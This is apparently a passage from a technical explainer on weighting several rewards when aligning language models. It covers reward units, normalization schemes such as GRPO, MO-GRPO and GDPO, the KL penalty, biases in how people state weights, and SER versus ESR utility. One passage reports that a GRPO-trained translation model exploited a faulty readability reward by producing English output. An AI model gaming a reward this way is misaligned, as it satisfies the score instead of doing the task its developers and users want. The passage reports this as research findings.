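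Karouzos and Aletras measured a model's range from one end of the slider to the other. This range cannot show whether there is a jump, because a slider that only switched between two outcomes could have the widest range. To find a jump, a developer has to measure the outcomes at intermediate weights and test more weights between neighbours whose outcomes differ sharply.

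## How reward scale changes what a weight means

The weight at which a slider jumps also depends on the units of the rewards. In the two-response example with an even reference model, the essay (1, 0) and the one-line reply (0, 1) are equally likely at $w = 0.5$. If the developers multiply every brevity score by 4, the reply scores (0, 4) and the even split moves to the weight at which

$$w \cdot 1 = (1-w) \cdot 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 0.8.$$

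The responses and the user are the same as before, but with $\beta = 0.05$ the user now gets almost only one-line replies if they leave the slider at 0.5. The slider is also more sensitive, because the range of weights that gives between 10% and 90% essays shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.04.

### Converting weights

A weight is a value per unit of reward, so if developers multiply a reward by 4, its weight has to fall to a quarter. If they multiply each reward $i$ by $k_i$, the weights that express the old trade-off are

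$$w_i' = \frac{w_i / k_i}{\sum_j w_j / k_j}.$$

In the example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) become (0.5, 0.125), which rescale to (0.8, 0.2). Likewise, (0.7, 0.3) becomes about (0.90, 0.10). Adding a constant to a reward requires no conversion, because it raises every response's score equally.

Rescaling stretches the axes of the front but keeps straight lines straight, so it doesn't change which points are supported and therefore reachable. It does change how much of the slider each part of the front takes up. If the developers multiply brevity by 100, the trade-offs that used to lie between weights of 0.4 and 0.6 now lie between 0.985 and 0.993, where a slider that moves in steps of 0.01 has only one position.

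### Why reward-model scores have no natural unit

A word count has a unit, but the scores of a reward model trained on human comparisons do not. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe the usual way to fit these scores, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

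Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The difference is the log-odds that an annotator picks the higher-scoring response. A difference of 1 means that annotators pick it 73% of the time, and a difference of 4.6 means 99%.

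The size of the reward unit is a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model in which random noise with spread $s$ affects the comparison. In that model, the probability of preferring one response to another is $\sigma(\Delta r / s)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. Bradley-Terry is the case where $s = 1$, so it in effect measures quality in units of annotator noise.

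*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varies this noise in simulations. A simulated annotator labels a pair correctly with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. Labels are random at $\kappa = 0$ and perfect when $\kappa$ is very large. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of these labels would recover $\kappa$ times the true differences, so more consistent annotators produce a reward on a larger scale. With perfectly consistent labels, larger differences always fit better, so the scale depends on when the developers stop training.

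Suppose annotators compare a longer and a shorter answer. Only 65% pick the longer answer as more thorough, because thoroughness is hard to judge, while 95% pick the shorter answer as briefer, because length is easy to judge. The fitted reward differences are 0.62 for thoroughness and 2.94 for brevity. At equal weights the shorter answer wins, and the longer one wins only if the weight on thoroughness is above 0.83. The labels measure only how reliably annotators could tell the answers apart on each quality, not how much a user cares about either.

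Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example with two qualities, each judged against a reference response. A response that wins 90% of the time on both qualities has the same summed score as one that wins 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. At equal weights, a rise from 90% to 99% on one quality therefore makes up for a fall from 90% to 45% on the other. Many users would reject that exchange, and the researchers propose applying a nonlinear transformation to the scores before adding them.

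*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more drastic remedy, an algorithm called GOPO that discards the scores and keeps only the ranking of the responses to a prompt. The stated reason is that raw scores have no inherent meaning. This is an overstatement if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because differences between scores are then log-odds. Ranking also causes a problem when there are several rewards, because one step in rank counts the same whether the responses differ slightly or enormously.

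Training a reward model to predict ratings instead of choices avoids part of the problem. Wang and colleagues did this for their directional preferences, and in one of their two datasets, people had rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The annotators' scale then defines what a point means, but a user still has to decide how many points of brevity one point of helpfulness is worth.

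### What a normalized weight depends on

Developers often try to make rewards comparable by normalizing them. A z-score subtracts the average of a reward and divides by its standard deviation $s_i$. If both numbers are fixed, the subtraction does not affect the policy, so a weight $w_i$ on the z-score acts like a weight $w_i/s_i$ on the original reward. The weight is now the value of one standard deviation, so its meaning depends on which responses the developers used to measure that deviation.

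Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In Llama-3.2-3B's Chinese translations, the standard deviation of readability was 10.9 times that of accuracy for social media posts and 24.3 times for speech. With equal weights on the normalized rewards, a point of accuracy would be worth 10.9 points of readability if developers normalized on social media posts and 24.3 if they normalized on speech. The ratio also depended on the model. For literary texts translated into Japanese, it was 3.1 with Llama and 2.5 with Qwen2.5-3B. So if developers compute z-scores from a reference model's outputs, replacing that model changes the trade-off that a slider position represents.

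Z-scoring Bradley-Terry rewards over many prompts can distort their weights, because the standard deviation includes differences between the prompts' average scores, which the preference labels do not determine. Suppose two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, but only the first has average scores that vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. Its overall standard deviation is about 2.2, so z-scoring cuts its effective weight by more than half. The variation between prompts should not count, because the model can only choose among responses to the prompt it receives.

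Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest observed score and divides by the range, so that every reward runs from 0 to 1. A weight then gives the value of going from the worst observed score to the best. A user has to know both scores to set the weight sensibly, and people tend to pay too little attention to ranges. The scaling also depends on the most extreme responses. If thoroughness scores lie between 2 and 4 and a single garbled response scores −6, the range grows from 2 points to 10 and the effective weight on thoroughness falls to a fifth of what it was.

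Fixed constants at least keep the exchange rate between rewards the same throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues tested this by measuring the mean and variance of each reward on older translation data and keeping those values fixed. Training improved without sacrificing accuracy to readability, and did only slightly worse than with their own method of recalculating the constants for every prompt. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than where normalization happens, but warn that fixed constants may make training unstable on texts from other domains.

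### Normalizing within each group of responses

GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, adds up each response's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. This normalization rescales only the total, so it doesn't change the balance between the rewards. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the reward with the larger spread has more influence on the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the advantage of 0.20 and 0.98.

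In *Two is better than one* (2026), the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model peaked early and then drifted down when training added two rewards before normalizing, but stayed at its peak when training normalized each reward separately.

GRPO can also cancel a weight. If all the responses in a group are equally correct and differ only in length, the weight on length multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized reward, so any positive weight gives the same advantages.

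MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding. With weights, the advantage of response $g$ is

$$A_g = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_i(x,y_g) - \mathrm{mean}_i}{\mathrm{std}_i}.$$

Multiplying the brevity reward by 4 now has no effect, because its standard deviation grows by the same factor. Ichihara and colleagues used equal weights and left other weights to future work.

In the Japanese translation test, GRPO raised Llama's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its translations were in English, and these scored as readable because they contained no difficult Japanese words. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred MO-GRPO's output to the original model's 69% of the time and GRPO's 36% of the time.

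But much of this advantage arose because MO-GRPO's scaling kept the model from exploiting a faulty readability reward. In the Chinese test, 69% of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, and the judge preferred its outputs only 33% of the time. After Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for the wrong language, only 1.2% were in the wrong language and the judge preferred the model's outputs 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 0.6% and 74.0%.

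*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward in the same way, applies the weights, and then normalizes again across the whole batch. It starts from a different problem. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better response passes one more test than the other or two more. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

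Three models were trained on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten. GDPO's largest advantage in accuracy was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO didn't improve its accuracy but avoided most of the drop that occurred with GRPO.

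Two later studies also compared GDPO with GRPO while testing methods of their own. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained models to call software tools, and Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write code. The scores below are average percentages on each study's own benchmarks:

| Task and study | Parameters | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 30.2 | 32.8 |
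| | 3 billion | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| | 3 billion | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Coding, Hu and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| | 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| | 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 |

The advantage of GDPO is therefore less consistent than the original results suggested. The method of Hu and colleagues beat both algorithms at every size, reaching 51.5% with the largest model. It keeps the weighted sum and changes only the common denominator, from the standard deviation of the total to a number based on the correlations between rewards. This leaves the developer's relative weights unchanged, so a method can improve on GRPO without rebalancing the objectives.

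### Weights that change during training

Normalizing each reward separately within a group makes the exchange rate between rewards depend on what the model currently writes. Suppose a group contains two responses scored (1, 0), one scored (0, 1) and one scored (0, 0). At equal weights, the three successful responses have the same weighted sum before normalization. But only one response succeeds on the second reward, so that reward has a smaller standard deviation and success on it counts for more. The response scored (0, 1) gets an advantage of 0.32, while those scored (1, 0) each get 0.18.

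*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this can happen in general and presents it as a benefit, because training keeps information about the separate rewards. It is a drawback for a user who chose her weights as exchange rates, because training favours one of two responses she values equally.

Normalizing each reward separately also discards the size of the difference between responses. In a group of two, each reward contributes +0.71 to one response and −0.71 to the other, however far apart their scores are. With equal weights, a small gain in brevity can therefore offset a large loss of thoroughness.

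Small differences become more common as training succeeds. He et al. give an example in which the model has nearly mastered one reward, whose scores vary by only ±0.05. Normalization inflates this noise to ±1.41, almost as large as the ±1.73 of a reward the model is still learning, and reverses the ranking of two responses. Their method, SAW, gives each reward extra weight in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so rewards that hardly vary lose influence. A developer can multiply these automatic weights by fixed priorities, but the resulting exchange rate between rewards still changes at every step.

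SAW also needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to a reward changes its mean. Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero. When a reward model has no known minimum, He et al. suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch, but the weights then depend on the lowest-scoring response in that batch.

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing a reward's weight still changes a model's behavior. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to learn than correct mathematics.

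GDPO's normalization may add to the effect. When half of 16 responses are too long, the length advantage of a response within the limit is 1.9 higher than that of a response over it. When only one response is too long, the difference is 4. Halving the weight on length then only returns its influence to roughly what it was when half the responses were too long.

The weights had more predictable effects after Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that a short answer earned credit only if it was correct. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With GDPO and equal weights, changing the reward raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

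### The size of the weights and the KL penalty

In the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, the weights and $\beta$ appear only in the ratio $R_{\mathbf{w}}(y)/\beta$. Multiplying every weight by a constant $c$ gives

$$\frac{c\,R_{\mathbf{w}}(y)}{\beta} = \frac{R_{\mathbf{w}}(y)}{\beta/c},$$

which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. In the two-response example with an even reference and $\beta = 0.2$, weights of (0.6, 0.4) give the essay 73% of the time. Weights of (1.2, 0.8) give it 88% of the time, exactly as (0.6, 0.4) would with $\beta = 0.1$.

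Two unrestricted weights thus control both the balance between the rewards and the distance from the reference model. If the interface requires the weights to sum to 1, the user can set only the balance, and the developer sets the overall strength of the rewards for everyone by fixing $\beta$.

The overall size of the weights can matter more than their ratio. With the reference model that writes the two-paragraph answer B 90% of the time, training at weights (0.5, 0.5) and $\beta = 0.1$ lowered B's share to 77%. Multiplying both weights by 5 would lower it to 6%, while halving them would leave it at about 84%. A user who prefers B would therefore want smaller weights, but a slider that rescales weights to sum to 1 converts (0.25, 0.25) back to (0.5, 0.5).

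Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, offer the second control separately. Their model takes weights that sum to 1, and a user can also change $\beta$ after training, which moves her to a different front. If $s_0$ is the score that the original model gives a response and $s_\beta$ the score after training with $\beta$, the score for a penalty of $c\beta$ is

$$s_{c\beta} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)s_0 + \frac{1}{c}\,s_\beta.$$

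For language models, one can read these scores as log-probabilities of whole responses, up to a constant. Setting $c = 2$ averages the two models' log-probabilities, which gives the 84% in the example with B without any new training. But language models generate one token at a time, and averaging the log-probabilities at each token only approximates the formula.

Converting weights can also change the effective strength of the KL penalty. After the developers multiply brevity by 4, the converted weights (0.8, 0.2) restore the balance, but rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the weighted reward 1.6 times as large as before. To get the same policy at every slider setting, the developers would also have to adjust $\beta$ by a factor that depends on the weights. Other scaling conventions have similar effects. Wang and colleagues use directional preferences whose squared components sum to 1, as in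 (0.8, 0.6). This doesn't affect their method, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, but under a KL penalty the equal-preference vector (0.71, 0.71) would act like weights of (0.5, 0.5) with $\beta$ reduced by 29%.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change training. In the original reward units, the coefficient on the penalty for moving away from the reference model is then roughly $\beta$ times that standard deviation for each prompt. When the responses to a prompt hardly differ in weighted reward, the penalty is also small, and training can move the model about as far from the reference as it does on prompts where the responses differ a lot.

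## Biases in the weights people state

After developers settle the units of the rewards, someone must choose the weights. Decision analysts help people choose between options that differ in several ways, such as jobs, apartments or sites for nuclear waste. Since the 1970s they have studied how well people can put numbers on what matters to them, and have found that the numbers depend a good deal on how the analyst asks.

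### What a weight stands for

Keeney and Raiffa set out the standard framework, multi-attribute value theory, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An attribute is one measured quality of an option, much as an objective is one scored quality of a response. If attributes contribute to value independently, the overall value of an option $x$ is

$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1,$$

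where $v_i$ runs from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. The weight $w_i$ is therefore the value of moving attribute $i$ all the way from its worst level to its best, relative to the same move on the other attributes.

Suppose a user wants an assistant to answer questions about long documents. Its answers can cover 50% to 100% of the main points, run from 800 words down to 200, and take from 20 seconds down to 5. Her weights are 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for length and 0.2 for waiting time. If value rises evenly across each range, gaining ten percentage points of coverage is worth 0.1 to her, the same as cutting 200 words.

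Now suppose the longest possible answer is 500 words instead of 800. Her tastes are the same, but moving from the worst length to the best now saves 300 words instead of 600, so it is worth half as much. Her weights should change to about 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24. If she keeps the old ones, ten points of coverage are worth only 100 words.

The question "How important is harmlessness?" therefore has no answer until the user knows the range. The same person should give harmlessness a very different weight if the worst response is a tactless joke than if it is working instructions for a weapon. This complaint was already familiar in 1980, when *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* criticized several methods of choosing weights for not ensuring that the weights are proportional to the relative value of unit changes, as a weighted sum requires.

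### Swing weighting and trade-off questions

In swing weighting, the question states the range of each attribute. The analyst first describes an answer with every attribute at its worst level: 50% coverage, 800 words and a wait of 20 seconds. The user then picks the attribute she would most like to move to its best level, in this case coverage, which gets 100 points. She picks shortening the answer to 200 words as the next most valuable move and gives it 60 points because it is worth 60% as much to her as the first. The shorter wait gets 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

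With trade-off questions, the user compares two imaginary answers and never states a weight at all. The first answer has the best length, 200 words, and the worst coverage and wait. The second has the worst length and wait, but she can raise its coverage from 50% until she likes both answers equally. If she stops at 80%, the two values are equal:

$$w_{\text{length}} \cdot 1 = w_{\text{coverage}} \cdot v_{\text{coverage}}(80\%) = 0.6\, w_{\text{coverage}}.$$

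A second question replaces length with waiting time. If she stops at 70% coverage, the weight on waiting time is 0.4 times the weight on coverage. Since the weights sum to 1, they are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real answers rarely agree this closely, but disagreement is useful because the analyst can ask the user to reconsider.

The calculation assumed that value rises evenly with coverage. Analysts can check this by asking for a midvalue, the level that splits the range into two parts the user values equally. If the user says that going from 50% to 70% is worth as much as going from 70% to 100%, then 80% coverage has a value of about 0.67, and the ratio of the two weights is also about 0.67. Swing weights do not depend on this curve, because users compare only the ends of each range. But a developer who multiplies raw coverage by a swing weight is again assuming that value rises evenly.

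Trade-off questions can also expose preferences that the additive formula cannot represent. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had people match two apartments on two attributes, then changed the level of a third attribute in both and asked whether they were still indifferent. If the answer changes, the value of one attribute depends on another. For example, an assistant's user might want more detail in a harmless answer and less in a dangerous one. The additive formula would misrepresent what she wants, whatever the weights, because it adds the same value for a given level of detail in both cases.

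### Ranges have too little effect

In experiments on range sensitivity, people weight the same attributes over narrower and wider ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared weights that people stated directly as ratios with weights inferred by regression. Both kinds of weights changed less than the theory requires, and the shortfall was larger for the stated ratios. On an index where 1 is the full adjustment, the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34.

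In the example with the assistant, halving the range of lengths should cut the points for length from 60 to 30. Someone who made only a third of that change would give length 50 points, so ten points of coverage would be worth 120 words instead of 200.

After two experiments, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their weights when an experimenter makes a rather artificial change to the options. On this view, a person who calls harmlessness "very important" is thinking of the harm that AI systems in general might do, and her answer is reasonable for that range. But von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on people's own intuitive ranges and found them no better than weights given for other ranges. An analyst would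 also have to know what range a person had in mind before using her weight.

Swing and trade-off questions produce weights that are more sensitive to an attribute's range than direct questions do. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range, while swing and trade-off weights reflected it better. In a later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that direct ratios and the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two attributes at a time, were also significantly less sensitive than swing and trade-off weights.

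Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, class range insensitivity among the biases that are hard to correct, and warn that even swing and trade-off weights can suffer from it. They advise against asking for importance directly, for instance by having people divide 100 points between attributes. They report that most analysts use a simple method such as swing weighting and check the results against a few trade-off questions.

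### Splitting and equalizing

The list of attributes also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, described three objectives to people using three, four, five or six attributes. People put significantly more weight on the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

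A second bias, equalizing, is the tendency to give every attribute a similar weight. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains that both biases arise because people start from equal weights within each group of attributes and then don't adjust them far enough towards what they want.

Suppose a user's considered weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.2 for brevity and 0.3 for safety, and she moves only halfway from equal weights to these. Then suppose the interface replaces the safety slider with three sliders for privacy, dangerous instructions and offensive language, each worth 0.1 to her:

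| | Considered weight | Stated with 3 sliders | Stated with 5 sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Brevity | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Safety, total | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Each safety slider ends up at 0.15, halfway between 0.1 and an equal share of 0.2. Together they outweigh helpfulness, although she considers helpfulness much more important than safety. If she first divided the weight among the three main objectives and only then split the safety weight into parts, the total for safety would stay at 0.32.

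Experiments support this two-stage approach, at least for reducing equalizing. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, had 146 university students weight the attributes of public transport with five methods, both from a flat list and in a hierarchy. The hierarchy reduced equalizing with all five methods. Swing weighting, which helps people account for ranges, showed more equalizing than the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method, which has people compare every attribute with the most and the least important one.

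More widely spread weights are not necessarily more accurate, because people may really care about several attributes almost equally. An experiment with known answers is more informative. In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei (2021) compared the actual values with students' estimates from swing weighting and SMART, a method that starts with 10 points for the least important attribute and works upwards. Both methods gave estimates that were too high for the less important attributes and too low for the more important ones, as one would expect if people adjust too little from their starting point.

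Splitting may not always make weights worse. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also describe an omission bias, in which people overlook objectives they would accept as important if somebody mentioned them. A user who sees only the word "safety" may not think of privacy, and the extra weight she gives to three sliders may partly correct that oversight. The 1988 experiment cannot separate this correction from bias, because nobody knows the subjects' true weights. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt add that other researchers have criticized how the splitting experiments were set up.

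### The same person, different weights

If people had stable weights in their heads, every sound method would recover the same ones. The largest test of this idea here is *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), an online experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each named three jobs they might take, chose two to five attributes such as salary, and weighted the attributes with five methods in random order.

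On average, direct weighting, swing weighting and trade-off questions gave the most important attribute about 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second most important. SMART gave somewhat larger ratios, and the analytic hierarchy process gave a ratio of about 3.8. With two attributes, a ratio of 1.4 means weights of 0.58 and 0.42, while a ratio of 3.8 means 0.79 and 0.21.

Much of the gap came from the way the hierarchy process turns words into numbers. People choose a phrase such as "strongly more important", which counts as a ratio of 5 on the usual scale. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave about half the subjects a different scale, on which the same phrase counts as 2.33. These subjects chose each phrase about as often as the others did, so their average ratio fell to about 2.3. They apparently reacted to the words and paid little attention to the numbers.

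People also favoured certain numbers when they were free to choose. In swing weighting, 62% used only multiples of ten, and hardly anyone went below 10. Somebody who writes 100 and 80 for two attributes will often write 100, 80 and 50 for three, so the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows with the number of attributes. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may use the numbers only to rank the attributes. If so, a slider position of 0.8 shows little more than that the user cares about that attribute more than the others.

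The experiment also tested whether it helps to show the ranges. Subjects who saw the range of each attribute during the pairwise comparisons gave weights that did not differ from those of subjects who didn't. This is only weak evidence that showing ranges doesn't help, because all the subjects had already seen the ranges in other parts of the experiment. They may also have ignored the ranges throughout.

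Trade-off questions also had problems. About one in ten subjects lowered the adjustable attribute to its worst level, which implies that the other attribute has a weight of zero. Such a subject might rate a job with the best salary and the worst career prospects no higher than a job with the worst of both. Few people who care about salary would agree with that on reflection. In an earlier study of 200 subjects, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt compared four methods for rating nuclear waste sites and also found that people struggled to answer trade-off questions consistently.

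The direction of a trade-off question also affects the weights people state. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weight rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. In one version, people improved the most important attribute from its worst level until it matched a full improvement in another. In the second, they improved each of the other attributes until it matched a full improvement in the least important one. If people stop adjusting too soon, the first version understates the value of the middle attribute and the second overstates it.

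The results fitted this prediction. The same people answered both versions, and their average weight for the middle attribute was 0.27 in the first and 0.33 in the second, while that for the most important attribute was 0.59 and 0.55. Sun and colleagues recommend combining the two sets of answers, which gave weights of 0.58 for the most important attribute and 0.30 for the middle one. That is sensible if the errors cancel out, but a method that fits both sets would probably produce weights between the two anyway, and there were no true weights to compare them with. The questions were also hard. Sun and colleagues excluded 68 of the 404 people who finished because they gave values outside the allowed ranges or the same value for every midpoint.

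Sun and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of recalling preferences they already have. Some of the disagreement between methods may therefore not be error. In that case, an analyst can help someone form a consistent view, but there may be no exact weight vector to discover.

### How much the biases matter in practice

Different weights often lead to the same decision. In the job experiment, all five methods ranked the same job first for 69% of the subjects. With only three jobs to choose from, though, weights can change a lot before a different job ranks first.

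Researchers know less about these biases in decisions outside the laboratory. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised to find no reports of them in real applications and asked whether they might be artifacts of the experiments. They concluded that the risk is real but that practitioners had ignored it. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found that most of the research on biases was 15 to 30 years old. Newer experiments have mainly added evidence on equalizing and the effect of starting points.

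None of these experiments involved a language model, so they don't measure how large the biases are for someone steering an assistant. The point about ranges still applies, because it follows from what a weight means. Interfaces seldom show the ranges. Lee and colleagues, for example, put the instruction "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in their prompts, but a user cannot work out from it what the least harmless or most helpful response would look like.

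A developer could show the user two sample responses for each objective, one near each end of what the model can produce, and ask for swing weights. Training weights apply to each unit of reward, so the developer would then divide each swing weight by the difference in reward between the two samples. Suppose the user gives 100 points to the improvement in helpfulness and 50 to the improvement in harmlessness, and the samples differ by 4 reward points in helpfulness and 1 in harmlessness. One reward point is then worth 25 for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness, so the training weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and harmlessness gets the larger weight even though the user values its improvement less.

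Developers have reason to choose the number of sliders carefully, because the splitting results suggest that replacing one safety slider with three may unintentionally raise the total weight on safety. Starting all the sliders at the same value would probably make this worse, since people tend to adjust too little from a starting point. A developer who wants three separate safety controls could have users first set one overall safety weight, then divide it among the three.

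Small errors in the weights can matter more for a language model than for a choice between three jobs. The average weight on the most important attribute differed by 0.04 between the two versions of the trade-off questions. In the two-response example with an even reference model and $\beta = 0.05$, raising the weight on thoroughness by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.54, raises the share of essays from 50% to 83%.

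## Average results or single responses

A user can enter exactly the right weights and still dislike most of what she reads, if she judges each response on its own. The scalarized expected return (SER) and the expected scalarized return (ESR) differ in whether the averaging or her utility function comes first:

$$\mathrm{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\mathbf{r}(x,y)]\big), \qquad \mathrm{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))\big].$$

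If $u$ is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}[r_i].$$

With other utility functions the order can matter a great deal. These are the results in the three-response example for the user who judges by the lower of the two rewards, $u(\mathbf{v}) = \min(v_1, v_2)$:

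| Policy | Average rewards | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the two-paragraph answer B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Essay A or one-line reply C, half each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model that writes A, B and C equally often | (0.467, 0.467) | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| The same model trained at equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$ | (0.484, 0.484) | 0.484 | 0.062 |

If she judges each response on its own, she wants B every time. No linear weights make B the favoured response. Randomization cannot help her either, because ESR is an average of the utilities of single responses and so never exceeds the utility of the best one. Training at equal weights raises both average rewards, so a developer who looked only at the averages would count it as an improvement, but it cuts her utility per response by more than half (last two rows).

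*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with three actions and a utility function that adds the logarithms of two rewards. The best policy under SER mixes the two extreme actions equally, the best policy under ESR always takes the middle action, and linear weights never select the middle action.

Both of these utility functions favour balance and are concave. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) points out that ESR can never exceed SER for concave functions. For convex functions, ESR is never less than SER. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses $u(\mathbf{v}) = v_1^2 + v_2^2$ to compare two lotteries. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery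 has the higher SER, 18 to 12.02, but the second has the higher ESR, 19.4 to 19, because its rare (10, 2) outcome has such a high utility.

### Which criterion fits an assistant

The choice between SER and ESR depends on whether good results in some runs can make up for bad results in others. The usual advice, to use SER when a policy runs many times and ESR when it runs once, is therefore a little too simple. Hayes and colleagues compare two pollution rules for a power plant that runs every day. If the law limits emissions over a whole year, SER fits, because a clean day can make up for a dirty one. ESR fits if the law fines the plant for every day above a limit, since clean days don't cancel those fines.

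Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a bad answer isn't helped by the excellent answers other people received. ESR therefore fits such medical questions.

Over a long conversation, a user may prefer a detailed explanation followed by a few short replies to a medium-length answer every time, so for length it makes sense to apply her utility function to the total over the conversation. But a harmless response does not undo dangerous instructions in an earlier one, so a developer might set a minimum level of safety for every response.

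SER seems to suit a year of use only if the user judges the year as a whole. Suppose a model chooses between A and C by coin toss for each response, and the user's utility is the lower of her two average rewards at the end. Her expected utility is 0 after one response and 0.31 after four, and from 16 responses onwards it exceeds the 0.4 she would get from B every time. If each unsuitable response instead annoys her as it comes, she is annoyed by every one of 300 responses.

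Some of an operator's interests concern averages. If the price per token is constant, for example, the monthly bill increases linearly with average response length. User satisfaction, however, depends on the individual responses each user gets. If half the users always get essays and the other half always get one-line replies, the operator's dashboard shows a balanced (0.5, 0.5), but every user who wants balance has a utility of zero. An operator who cares about satisfaction should average the users' utilities instead of applying a utility function to their average rewards.

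### Utility on several timescales

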